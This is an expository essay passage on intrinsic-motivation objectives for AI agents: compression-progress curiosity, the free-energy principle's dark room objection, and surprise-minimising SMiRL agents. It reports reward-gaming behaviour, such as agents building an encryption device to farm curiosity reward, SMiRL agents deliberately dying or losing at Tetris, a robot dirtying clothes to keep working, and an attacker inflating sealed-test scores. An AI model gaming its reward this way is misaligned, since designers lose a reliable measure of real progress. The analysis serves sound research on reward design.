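Steve Rayhawk raised a similar objection, which Looks examined. It uses a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that stretches a random seed into a longer sequence that appears random. In Rayhawk's example, a seed of n bits produces a sequence of about 2ⁿ bits. An agent that learns the seed can store it instead of the sequence and save about 2ⁿ − n bits, so the reward can grow without limit as the seed gets longer.

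Looks points out that the reward disappears if computing time doesn't count against the agent and it can use any program. The agent can then write a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces the opening of the sequence. The program has to store only that opening, which takes about n bits, so learning the seed doesn't improve the compression.

Looks estimates that if each doubling of the running time counts as one bit, the seed would save at most about log₂ n bits. Without the seed, an agent stores the opening in n bits and tries all the seeds, which takes about n × 2ⁿ steps and adds n + log₂ n bits, for a total of about 2n + log₂ n bits. An agent that has the seed avoids the search, but it still stores n bits and needs at least about 2ⁿ steps to write out the sequence, which adds another n bits, for a total of about 2n bits.

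Penalizing computation time leaves a larger reward with Yudkowsky's device, because an agent with the key can write out a million bits in far fewer than 2²⁵⁶ steps. The table assumes that testing one key takes about 1,000 steps, that producing the whole stream from a known key takes about 30 million, and that the agent already knows how the device works.

| How the agent's compressor is judged | Cost before the key | Cost with the key | Reward |
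|---|---|---|---|
| Any program allowed, computing time free | about 2,260 bits | about 2,260 bits | about 0 |
| Any program allowed, one bit per doubling of time | about 2,520 bits | about 2,280 bits | about 240 bits |
| Only programs that the agent can finish running | about 1,000,000 bits | about 2,300 bits | about 998,000 bits |

Only the last row describes a possible agent, because no computer could try 2²⁵⁶ keys. In Schmidhuber's procedure, the agent has to evaluate each compressor on its history before it earns any reward, so a search that never finishes earns none. Looks concedes that the theory is meant for agents too limited to try every seed.

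As a remedy, Looks suggests weighting the reward by the importance of the data, so that an agent would earn reward for compressing books or images of faces but not for compressing a pseudorandom sequence. Looks considers this less elegant than the original principle but perhaps more practical. The designer would have to choose the weights carefully, because an agent rewarded for compressing images of faces might encrypt some of them.

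### Progress on someone else's data

Schmidhuber's formula rewards an agent for finding a better description of the past. He assumes that, in realistic worlds, explaining the past better can only help the agent predict the future. This is true of gravity, but discovering an encryption key that the device has stopped using doesn't help the agent predict what comes next.

Rewarding better predictions of new data wouldn't fix this if the agent controls the new data. The agent could have the device keep using each key for another million bits after revealing it. Its predictions would improve enormously without it learning anything of value.

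Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, measure progress on a fixed set of test data that the agent can neither choose nor inspect:

reward = test error before learning − test error after learning

If the agent also loses reward whenever it gets worse, its rewards add up to the total fall in test error, whatever it chooses to observe. Mittal and Gupta don't discuss encryption, but their result implies that Yudkowsky's device would earn the agent no reward, since knowing old keys wouldn't help it on the test. When they scored a learner on data from its own stream instead, its apparent progress was about 40 times its progress on the test.

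In another experiment, a program chose what to practise from 24 kinds of learnable grid puzzle and 8 kinds of random noise. It reached an accuracy of 38.7% with the test-based reward, 33.8% with a prediction-error reward and 37.6% when it chose at random. A program that never practised on noise reached 39.1%. The test-based reward was therefore much better than the prediction-error reward, but only slightly better than choosing at random.

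The test also has to stay secret. When Mittal and Gupta let an attacker see its exact test scores repeatedly, the attacker learned to raise them by more than it had actually improved. Rounding the scores, among other precautions, limited this. A fixed test also stops providing reward once the agent has learned everything on it.

### Interestingness as expected progress

Schmidhuber's more recent work aims at systems that never run out of things to learn. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) consider a system that creates its own data or tasks, learns from them and then creates more. Such a system has to decide whether something is worth studying before it uses computing time on it, but the original formula measures progress only afterwards. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as the compression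 progress an agent can expect from further effort, and ask whether past progress predicts it.

They describe data in two parts, a model and the details that the model leaves out. Usually, adding a bit to the model saves only one bit of detail, as when a program memorises its data. Sometimes a slightly larger model saves far more, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber call a drop and treat as a discovery. If the agent has examined models of up to t bits and found the last drop at m bits, then

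probability of another drop ≈ 2^−(t − m)

apart from a factor that depends on the length of the data. Searching 10 bits further without a discovery makes another one about a thousand times less likely. How recently the last discovery came matters much more than how large it was.

The result holds whether someone produced the data by typing random bits or by typing a random program and running it, but the expected progress is much larger for random programs. If the process that generates the data strongly favours programs that run quickly, the expected progress is close to zero, because any faster way to compress the data would already have turned up. Herrmann and Schmidhuber checked the theory by running every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, including about 2.3 billion programs in one language. In these tests, too, recent progress was a sign of further progress.

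This gives an agent a principled reason to give up on static. An agent that considered only its record of progress would also give up on the encrypted stream, since it makes none until the key appears. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber also let an agent use what it knows about the content of the data. An agent that knew how the device worked would expect to save almost a million bits very soon, so by their definition the stream would be extremely interesting. They also give special importance to a new object that makes what the agent already has easier to describe, as the key does for the stream.

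Herrmann and Schmidhuber's mathematics doesn't capture why the device works, because it concerns the shortest descriptions that exist, whether or not anyone can find them. A short program containing the key exists before the device reveals the key, so revealing it makes no difference in their theory. They assume that a well-calibrated learning system will come close to the best possible descriptions, but encryption is designed to prevent that for anyone without the key. The paper's main text does not address Yudkowsky's objection.

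A system could also ask a language model what people would find interesting, which would probably rule out a million encrypted 1s. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that this has worked in practice but doubt that it is enough, because an AI may learn most from things that people wouldn't think to study. But an agent that can ignore human interests could still build the device.

### A maximally curious AI

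In July 2023, Elon Musk presented a less formal version of the idea as a safety plan for his new company, xAI. NBC San Diego reported that he wanted to train an AI to be "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking". According to Fortune (2023), he reasoned that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together were probably less interesting than humanity. Musk preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which he said would require judgment calls.

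The theory of interestingness gives the argument some support. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that biological systems offer an almost endless supply of regularities, with each discovery leading to new puzzles. Human societies also keep producing new art, science and ways of living. A curious AI that planned far ahead would have a reason to preserve such sources of novelty, and perhaps to leave people free enough to keep surprising it.

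Musk has since sounded more fatalistic about the risks. In July 2025 he thought AI would "most likely" be good for mankind but wanted to be there to see it even if it wasn't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). A year later he advised enjoying the ride (The News International, 2026, *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis*). In August 2026 he explained why his company needed to build powerful AI before others did, but Landymore could not follow his explanation (2026, *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*).

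Scott Alexander opposed the 2023 plan in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. One problem with Musk's argument is that he compares humanity only with lifeless planets, while a powerful AI could also compare it with anything it might build from the same materials. If the AI measured how interesting something is by compression progress, it would prefer a device that encrypts 1s.

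Even an AI that found people more interesting than anything else might mistreat them. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, an online post, points out that such an AI might be curious about the effects of different methods of torture. The post also argues that making an AI maximally curious would be about as hard as giving it good values, so the plan wouldn't avoid the difficult part of the problem. Musk could answer that he meant curiosity about things that matter, pursued without cruelty. But the designers would then have to specify what matters and what counts as cruelty, and these are the kind of judgment calls he hoped to avoid.

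## The dark room objection to surprise minimisation

An agent rewarded for surprise can get stuck watching random noise. Under the free-energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, living things have the opposite aim of keeping the surprisal of their sensations low. A fish that often found itself on land would have sensations that are very improbable for a fish, and it would soon die. But critics ask why a creature that avoids surprise wouldn't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Defenders have given several answers, most of which add something to the creature, such as a fixed expectation or an interest in information.

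### A computable bound on surprisal

A creature can't easily calculate the surprisal of what it senses. It would have to add up the probability of that sensation over every possible state of the world, which is intractable, as Kenny (2025) explains in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*. Free energy replaces this sum with a quantity that depends on the creature's current belief about what caused the sensation, and that belief can be as simple as its brain requires. With o for the sensation, x for its cause, p for the creature's model of the world and q for its current belief,

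free energy = sum over x of q(x) × log₂( q(x) / p(o and x) )

The probability of o and x together is p(o) × p(x given o), so the sum separates into two terms:

free energy = −log₂ p(o) + sum over x of q(x) × log₂( q(x) / p(x given o) )

The first term is surprisal, and the second is the divergence between the creature's belief and the best belief it could hold, given its model. A divergence is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprisal. The two are equal when the creature holds that best belief.

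Suppose an animal's model gives even odds that there is food nearby. The model gives a certain smell a probability of 0.4 if there is food and 0.1 if there isn't, so the smell has an overall probability of 0.25 and a surprisal of 2 bits. When the animal notices the smell, it should raise its belief in food to 80%. Its free energy is 2.32 bits if it keeps its belief at 50%, and updating the belief reduces this to 2 bits. The animal can only lower it further by changing what it senses. If it walks away until the smell is gone, the surprisal falls to 0.42 bits.

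In the theory, action reduces the first term and perception reduces the second. In active inference, a creature acts to make its predictions come true. But nothing in the formula makes food attractive, and this animal reduces its surprisal by avoiding food.

### A creature that expects to eat

*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton poses a dilemma for the theory. If a creature takes its probabilities from how often it has met each raw sensation, it should shut out its senses or move to the least stimulating place it can find. If it can interpret its sensations however it likes, it never needs the dark room, but then the theory is true by definition. For example, a football spectator who sees the players running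 round the edge of the pitch could avoid surprise by deciding that this is an athletics meeting.

The objection assumes that a quiet room is available, but agents trained with a method called SMiRL have to work to keep their world predictable. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent used the delusion box to make its own dark room. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) extends the term "dark room" to any high-reward state that an agent won't leave, such as that of a laundry robot that dirties clean clothes to keep washing them. But that robot is creating work for itself, and its situation need not be predictable.

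Friston replies that surprise depends on the creature's model as well as on its sensations. The sensations in a dark room hardly vary, so their entropy is low, but each one is still surprising if the creature's model gives it a low probability. People expect food, warmth and change, so they leave. Friston notes that some animals have evolved to live in caves, and for them a dark room isn't surprising.

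Suppose a creature expects to be fed 90% of the time. In a dark room without food, each missed meal has a surprisal of log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits. In a lit room that always has food, each meal has a surprisal of log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, so the creature prefers the lit room. The comparison becomes closer if the view also counts, and the dark room's view never changes while the lit room shows one of several equally likely scenes at every meal.

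| What the creature expects | Dark room, no food | Lit room, 8 scenes | Lit room, 16 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food 90% of the time (ignoring the view) | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.15 bits |
| The same, plus the usual view in each room | 3.32 bits | 3.15 bits | 4.15 bits |
| Food 90% of the time, darkness 1% of the time | 9.97 bits | 3.17 bits | 4.17 bits |

In the second row, the creature has learned what each room looks like, and it would rather go hungry in the dark than eat in front of 16 changing scenes. In the third row, it also expects to be in the light, which gets it out of the dark again. Friston's reply therefore works, but only if the creature has the right expectations with the right strengths.

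### Expectations that evidence doesn't change

The example also assumes that the creature keeps expecting food after many missed meals. Suppose instead that its 90% estimate comes from experience, equivalent to ten mealtimes of which nine brought food, and that it updates the estimate after each mealtime. After eight missed meals in a row, it puts the chance of food at the next mealtime at 50%, so another miss has a surprisal of 1 bit. After 90 missed meals in a row, another miss has a surprisal of only 0.14 bits, while being fed would have a surprisal of 3.47 bits. If the creature survived that long, it would avoid food to minimise surprise.

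In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) make a similar point about predictive processing, a closely related theory in which the mind's core aim is to minimise its prediction errors. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who observes that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". They also ask why a thirsty person who predicts drinking should find water when it would often be easier to drop the prediction.

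One answer is that evidence can't change some predictions. Sun and Firestone, again following Klein, doubt this because people change their behaviour when the water is unsafe, when they are observing a religious fast or when they are on hunger strike. One could add an exception to the prediction for each case, but nobody is born knowing the rules of a fast, and with enough exceptions the prediction would only describe what the person does.

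In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) used a simulated agent to argue that the puzzle comes mainly from the assumption, in traditional computational theories of the mind, that an agent should have an accurate model of its world. Without that assumption, an agent's expectation of food can stay wrong and keep it looking for food. Similarly, a thermostat set to 20 °C heats a cold house because the room is colder than the setting and the setting doesn't change to match it.

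This avoids the starving creature's mistake, but it makes an expectation look much like a desire. In *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, Lundh (2026) accepts Friston's reply to the dark room objection but questions how the book turns values into beliefs. According to the textbook, an organism believes that the states it prefers are the likely ones. Lundh doubts that a bacterium has beliefs about what is likely, and adds that prescriptions can't be reduced to descriptions.

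Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply to Sun and Firestone that there is no essential difference between desires and predictions. Creatures make optimistic predictions, such as a steady blood sugar level during a famine, and hold them with varying degrees of confidence, or precision. If both the expectation and the sensation have bell-shaped uncertainty, the creature's belief is an average weighted by precision:

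belief = (precision of expectation × expected level + precision of sensation × sensed level) / (sum of the two precisions)

Suppose a creature expects a blood sugar level of 5 and senses 3. If the expectation has nine times the precision of the sensation, the creature believes the level is 4.8, which still conflicts with what it senses, so it has a reason to eat. If the precisions are reversed, it believes the level is 3.2 and has largely accepted its hunger. Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that a hunger striker's political expectations temporarily have higher precision than the bodily ones. Precision may be innate or come from habit, from other people, or from doing better than expected at reducing error.

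This explains how the same mismatch could lead to action in one case and resignation in another, but predicting which will happen requires knowing the precisions beforehand. Precision doesn't explain the hunger strike if the only evidence that the political expectation has higher precision is that the person isn't eating.

Sun and Firestone responded with a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020). They imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with a thermostat and a drip that supplies the right nutrients. The room would satisfy every bodily prediction, but they doubt that anyone would stay. To explain why people would leave, one could also attribute to them optimistic predictions about friends and hikes, but Sun and Firestone argue that calling a prediction optimistic presupposes a desire. Predicting a feast is optimistic for most people, but perhaps not for an ascetic,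 who might hope for a day of solitary meditation instead.

Sun and Firestone also point out that people often predict things they don't want. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may bring less cash and ask friends to keep watch. If people acted to make their predictions come true, this person would instead try to drink too much, and friends who heard the prediction would encourage it. A defender of the theory could reply that deep down the person predicts staying sober, but Sun and Firestone think this would require people to be implausibly ignorant of their own predictions.

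Some defenders of the free-energy principle also reject the appeal to optimism. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) objects that a creature that seeks dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" about finding itself in one. The paper returns to Friston's original reply that a creature stays in the dark only if its model makes darkness one of its characteristic states.

### The charge of triviality

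Sun and Firestone mainly worry that this kind of reply can explain anything. If people leave dark rooms because they predict they won't stay in them, they must also dance because they predict they won't stand still, and give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this with a dispute between the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour by the rewards that follow it, and the linguist Noam Chomsky. When Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves without any reward, Skinner answered that they find it rewarding. Chomsky objected that "reward" then explains nothing, because any behaviour would count as evidence of it.

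Thornton had raised a similar objection in the 2012 conversation, using four imaginary robots with cameras that all minimise surprise. Each robot films a football match and sees a patch of pink pixels. One expects solid objects, so it moves to sharpen the patch's edge and crashes into a barrier. One expects images made of blobs and does nothing. One expects fine textures and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The last understands the world as people do, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. The four robots share a goal but behave completely differently, so very little can be predicted from the goal alone.

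Friston answered that only one of the possible robots would have the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark wasn't satisfied, because one still has to specify the robot's job and the period over which to take the average. A wood contains many kinds of animal, and Clark doubted that the theory could identify the best one. Friston replied that one could rank them by average surprise. But then the dark room objection applies to species too, since an animal with a monotonous life would rank above an equally long-lived one with a varied life.

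Friston accepts that the theory contains a tautology and compares it with natural selection, where the fit survive and survivors are fit. He argues that free energy explains more than surprise does, because creatures that minimise free energy, a bound on surprisal, have to infer the causes of their sensations, which would explain why animals perceive at all. Thornton does not see how a particular way of bounding surprise would make anyone live longer.

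Van de Cruys and colleagues maintain that the theory is highly testable because, once an organism's body, niche and initial expectations are specified, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. A fair test would have to measure those expectations separately. For the creature that expects to be fed 90% of the time, researchers could estimate that figure from how strongly it reacts to a missed meal, then predict which of two new rooms it will choose. If they inferred the figure from the choice itself, the prediction could not fail.

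Others defend the principle by saying that it isn't meant to be testable. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, call it a framework whose value lies in the testable hypotheses it generates. Sun and Firestone reply that one can still ask which mental phenomena the framework helps to explain, and that its advocates have promised to explain all of them. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025) presents the dispute as an invented dialogue, in which a critic complains that a theory covering everything from bacteria to candle flames has lost its empirical content. Lundh defends the principle by saying that one has to work out what a creature minimises in each case, but if so, the principle alone doesn't predict whether a particular creature will leave the room.

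### Adding a reward for information

Explaining why creatures leave dark rooms doesn't explain why they explore. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) separates the two questions and regards the first as a misunderstanding about the word "surprise". The usual answer to the second is expected free energy, which scores a plan by what the creature expects to observe if it carries out the plan. With p* for the creature's preferences, written as probabilities,

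expected free energy = average of log₂( 1 / p*(o) ) − expected information gain

The agent chooses plans with a low score. The score is the surprisal it expects relative to its preferences, minus how much it expects its beliefs about hidden states to change. Expecting to learn more therefore lowers the score. Friston's example, which Lundh quotes, is that the first thing people do on entering a dark room is turn on the lights.

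In their main reply to Sun and Firestone, Seth and colleagues argue that a creature that wants to keep prediction error low over a long time has to learn how its world works, even if exploring increases the error for a while.

Suppose the creature in the Homeostatic Room is always fed and has nothing left to learn. Outside, it would be fed only 80% of the time but would learn 1 bit on the first day.

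| | Homeostatic Room | Outside, first day | Outside, once it has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal | 0.15 bits | 0.79 bits | 0.79 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Expected free energy | 0.15 bits | −0.21 bits | 0.79 bits |

The creature goes out for a day and then returns to the room for good. Information gain runs out in a fixed world, as it did for the ideal knowledge-seeking agents, so this term can delay the return to the dark room but not prevent it. If the world outside keeps changing, there may be a new bit to learn every day, and the creature will stay out. But a dial that it can spin to a new digit would also give it something new to learn.

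In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024) describe a related danger they call the curiosity trap. In their version of the formula, the information term is the agent's uncertainty about which state comes next, including uncertainty that learning can't remove. An agent following that term alone could therefore leave the dark room but get stuck at a noisy TV.

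Sun and Firestone object that Seth and colleagues never say how long the long term is. It could be a day, a lifetime or the history of the species, and one could accommodate almost any behaviour by choosing a suitable period. They also doubt that people do everything to improve their predictions. People replay favourite songs they know by heart, and terminally ill patients may take a long-awaited trip with little time left to use what they learn on it. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry reading or rollercoaster riding in detail.

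Another difficulty is that some problems need a quick answer. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished response, notes that an answer in the long run is no use when a lion is approaching. In standard versions of predictive processing, the senses pass on only the error in a prediction. If someone opens the front door and finds an elephant, they will need many guesses to identify it from a one-bit error signal. A signal detailed enough to identify it at once would carry as much information as the elephant's image, so sending only the error would not reduce the information sent. Klein thinks local versions of the theory sometimes succeed because other benefits outweigh this drawback.

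### Does the information term follow from the theory?

Seth and colleagues write that the information terms follow naturally from the mathematics and are not "bolted on ad hoc". In the same year, three of the four researchers behind that reply published a paper that casts doubt on this. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, asked what one gets by taking the original free energy and applying it to future observations, averaged over what the creature expects to see. They call the result the free energy of the future:

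free energy of the future = average of log₂( q(x given o) / p*(o and x) )

Like the original, this is an upper bound on surprisal, but averaged over the future. If the creature's inferences are exact, the bound equals the average surprisal in the table, 0.15 bits for the room and 0.79 bits outside, so the creature never goes out. Millidge and colleagues also write it as the inaccuracy of the creature's predictions plus its information gain, so between two plans with equally accurate predictions, the creature would choose the one from which it learns less.

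They then show that

expected free energy = free energy of the future − expected information gain

so the interest in information is "present by construction". Subtracting it also turns the upper bound into a lower one, at least when inference is accurate. Pushing down an upper bound limits how high surprisal can be, but pushing down a lower bound doesn't. In the example, the creature's expected free energy falls when it leaves the room, although its expected surprisal rises from 0.15 to 0.79 bits.

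Millidge and colleagues looked for another starting point that would lead to information gain. They propose that a creature should minimise the divergence between the future it predicts and the future it prefers, counting both observations and their causes. This objective includes the same information gain, and it reduces to ordinary free energy when the observation is known. They suggest one could therefore argue that the free-energy principle requires this objective instead.

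Their version also rewards the creature for going where observations are uncertain, even when it knows what causes them. An agent with no preference between heads and tails would rather toss a fair coin than look at one glued heads up, because the toss matches its even preferences and the glued coin differs from them by 1 bit. Under ordinary expected free energy, both options score 1 bit. Similarly, the creature that expects to be fed 90% of the time would rather miss one meal in ten at random than be fed every time. Both choices result from treating preferences as frequencies to match.

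A more recent theorem brings expected free energy closer to the original theory. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) adds two kinds of prior belief to the creature's model, one for its preferences and one to encourage exploration. If the exploratory priors have a particular form, then

free energy = average expected free energy of the creature's plans + cost of changing its beliefs

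The 2026 version has the same condition. Minimising free energy can therefore produce exploration without a separate objective, but only if the creature's model already contains priors of the right form. These priors are added to the model rather than the goal, as Friston's expectation of food was.

Kenny avoids the need for expected free energy by treating future observations as unknowns to infer, like hidden states, so a single divergence covers both perception and action. Kenny also points out that the free-energy principle "does not commit to a precise definition" of what a planning creature should minimise. If so, the principle is compatible with both exploring and staying in the dark room, and an information term has to be justified by how well it describes real behaviour.

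### A simulated agent with its sign reversed

Pazem and colleagues encountered the dark room problem while designing an agent that receives no external reward. The agent stores its model of the world as a network of situations joined by weighted links, and strengthens the links that led to correct predictions. Before giving it a task, they wanted it to explore without a goal, during what they call the wandering phase.

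The formula for expected free energy needs a set of preferences, so they had the agent prefer whatever its own model predicted, averaged over its possible actions. The expected free energy of an action then becomes

G = sum over next states of p(state after this action) × log₂( p(state after this action) / p(state averaged over actions) )

and the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(ζ × G), where ζ (zeta) is a number the designer sets. In active inference ζ is usually negative, so the agent favours actions with low expected free energy.

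Suppose the agent is in a quiet room with three actions. Waiting and turning round both keep it there, and the third takes it next door. If it starts by choosing each equally often, G is 0.58 bits for waiting or turning and 1.58 bits for leaving. With ζ at −1, the probability of leaving falls from 1/3 to 1/5. This raises the G of leaving, so further updates reduce the probability to 1/9, then 1/17, and so on towards zero. Pazem and colleagues recognise this as the dark room problem. Their solution is to make ζ positive during the wandering phase. With ζ at +1, the first update raises the probability of leaving from 1/3 to 1/2.

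They call G information gain, but it differs from the information gain in the lamp, coin and dial example. G measures how far an action's predicted result differs from the average result. A positive ζ therefore makes the agent vary its actions even when it has nothing to learn, as in the quiet room, where it already knows where all three actions lead.

Pazem and colleagues tested their agents on a task that required well-timed responses and on a grid where different places could look the same. The agents learned to tell such places apart, and after the wandering phase they could work out the best way to reach any target observation the researchers chose. But the wandering phase depends on choosing actions with high expected free energy, the reverse of the usual rule in active inference. The researchers could make that change because they wanted the agents to explore, but the theory still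 has to explain why animals are interested in exploring.

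## SMiRL: agents trained to keep their world predictable

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, rewarded agents for keeping surprisal low in worlds that fall into disorder unless the agent intervenes. With no other reward, the agents learned to play Tetris, dodge fireballs and keep their balance. But later researchers found that an agent with the same reward stood still in a calm maze. Several groups have since tried to combine the drive for order with a drive to explore.

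### A surprise now for a familiar future

SMiRL fits a probability distribution to the states that the agent has seen so far in the current episode. The reward is the log-probability of the present state:

reward = log₂ p(present state)

This reward is surprisal with the sign reversed. The record starts over in each episode, so the agent has no fixed expectations like those Friston relied on. Instead, it comes to prefer whatever it has seen often.

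Each observation earns a reward now and also makes the same observation more probable later. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can stand in changing weather or build a shelter. Suppose there are eight equally likely kinds of weather, and the inside of the shelter always looks the same. The robot estimates the probability of each of these nine views as

p(view) = (times seen so far + 1) / (steps so far + 9)

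where the added 1 keeps an unfamiliar view from having a probability of zero. After eight steps, the robot has seen each kind of weather once, and it can now stay outside or go into a finished shelter.

| Average surprisal | Outside | In the shelter |
|---|---|---|
| 1st step | 3.09 bits | 4.09 bits |
| 2nd step | 3.10 bits | 3.17 bits |
| 3rd step | 3.10 bits | 2.66 bits |
| 4th step | 3.11 bits | 2.32 bits |
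| 10th step | 3.13 bits | 1.38 bits |
| Total for the first four steps | 12.40 bits | 12.24 bits |

Going inside brings an extra bit of surprise at first and lowers the robot's total surprise only from the fourth step onward, so a robot that plans fewer than four steps ahead stays in the rain.

To plan like this, the agent needs a summary of the states it has seen, so SMiRL gives it the parameters of the distribution and the number of steps so far, along with the current state. Without this information, the robot couldn't predict whether its next look at the shelter wall would have a surprise of 4 bits or 1. Because the reward now depends only on what the agent can observe, an ordinary learning program can discover that some states are worth visiting for their effect on the distribution.

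Berseth and colleagues tested SMiRL in a maze called HauntedHouse, where enemies chase the agent and the doors to a safe room move between episodes. Trained agents put up with more surprise early on while they looked for the doors. Agents trained with SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to find the room, so the researchers added a novelty bonus based on visit counts. The two rewards can work together because the bonus compares a state with everything seen in training, while SMiRL compares it only with the current episode.

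### Tetris, fireballs and a cliff

The Tetris board was 4 squares wide and 10 high, with pieces made of three squares. SMiRL separately estimated the probability that each square was full. If a square has been empty for 90% of the episode, the penalty is 0.15 bits for leaving it empty and 3.32 bits for filling it. Clearing rows keeps the board close to a familiar, nearly empty state. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played without losing, as well as an agent rewarded for not losing. Agents rewarded for novelty or prediction error built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores fell.

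The researchers also used two scenarios from VizDoom, a research platform based on the game Doom. In both, enemies throw fireballs. SMiRL agents learned to dodge the fireballs, while the novelty-seeking agents did worse as training went on.

In other tests, a simulated humanoid slid towards a cliff at 1 metre per second, stood on a treadmill moving backwards at the same speed, or balanced on a narrow pedestal while the simulation pushed it and threw boxes at it. SMiRL reduced falls in all three. The humanoid braced itself against the ground at the cliff edge and jumped forward on the treadmill. Novelty-seeking agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal.

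A fall could end the episode in these tests, so the agents might have stayed upright just to keep collecting reward. When Berseth and colleagues made every episode the same length, SMiRL still reduced falls from the cliff and the pedestal, but the agents had difficulty learning the treadmill task.

Curious agents had learned to avoid dying because it returned them to a familiar opening screen, but that familiarity made dying attractive to SMiRL agents. In Doom, they tried to die as soon as possible, so the researchers had to make them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, they lost quickly by stacking every piece in one tower, which kept the board predictable until the game ended. The researchers fixed this by clearing the board after a loss but continuing the episode. The good results in these two games therefore depended on designers who noticed the problem and changed the training setup.

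A designer can also influence what SMiRL keeps stable. When Berseth and colleagues started the distribution with a picture of a box or a checkerboard, the Tetris agent built something similar. The picture gave the agent an initial preference, much as Friston's creature starts out expecting food. SMiRL can supplement a task reward too. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added SMiRL's reward, with a weight of about 0.12, to that of a program that influences energy use through prices, and energy use became steadier.

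### The same reward in a calm world

Berseth and colleagues call a world unstable if it becomes disordered without any purposeful action by the agent. To measure this, they estimated the entropy of the states visited by three agents: one acting at random, one using the novelty bonus RND, and one using SMiRL. The numbers depend on how each program represents a state, so they can be compared only within a row.

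| Game | Random | RND | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | 19.9 | 19.6 | −23.4 |
| Assault | 181.8 | 193.1 | 124.9 |
| Gravitar | 167.8 | 198.6 | 141.3 |
| Berzerk | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 |
| River Raid | 269.1 | 264.4 | 274.9 |

In Tetris and DefendTheLine, random play already produces about as much entropy as novelty seeking, and an agent needs skill to reduce it. In Berzerk, by contrast, SMiRL barely lowers the entropy, but a novelty seeker can raise it considerably. In River Raid, SMiRL failed at its own goal and ended up with more entropy than random play. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly in most Atari games for this reason.

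In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) built two simple worlds to compare an agent that minimises surprise with one that maximises it. In Butterflies, the agent can catch butterflies that move at random. Each catch removes a source of disorder, so the minimiser caught them and the maximiser avoided them. In Maze, only the agent moves. The minimiser stood still, while the maximiser explored and found the exit.

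Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, repeated the test on 10 by 10 grids. Even at its best, SMiRL reached the exit in about 1% of episodes, while RND reached it in 100%. In Butterflies, SMiRL caught an average of 2.71 butterflies per episode, only slightly more than the 2.29 expected from random movement. RND caught 3.26. A surprise minimiser therefore has something useful to do in a disorderly world, but won't necessarily do it better than a novelty seeker.

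SMiRL uses the same reward formula in Tetris and in the maze. The formula is harmless, and even useful, when the environment keeps disturbing the agent and the agent can restore order only by doing what the designer wanted. If the environment is already orderly, the agent earns the most reward by doing nothing. A designer therefore has to know which kind of environment the agent will face, but that can change, since a robot that works in a quiet house may one day have to deal with a fire.

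### Hiding from disorder or controlling it

An agent that sees only part of a disorderly world may be able to look away from the disorder. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested SMiRL in a world with an empty room and a room full of moving particles. The agent could stop a particle permanently by tagging it, but it saw only a small area around itself. It often stayed in the empty room and left the particles moving.

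Their remedy, IC2, applies the reward to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. The agent has a model that keeps track of things it can't currently see. If a goat wanders out of view, the agent becomes less certain where the goat is, and looking away no longer helps. The reward is

reward = −(divergence of the current belief from the average belief so far in the episode)

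The agent earns the most reward when its belief about the world stays the same. It can keep that belief stable by finding the goat and building a fence around it.

In three simulated worlds, IC2 agents were far more reliable than SMiRL agents at finding moving objects and stopping them, or at shooting approaching monsters. Agents rewarded only for information about the current state tended to watch moving objects without stopping them. In Doom, such an agent kept a nearby monster in the centre of its view because the monster's movements continually provided new information.

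IC2 works only if the model includes the goat. An agent that has never encountered a goat has no uncertainty about it and can sit still. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a second policy to explore whatever the model didn't yet capture, and used its experience to improve the model.

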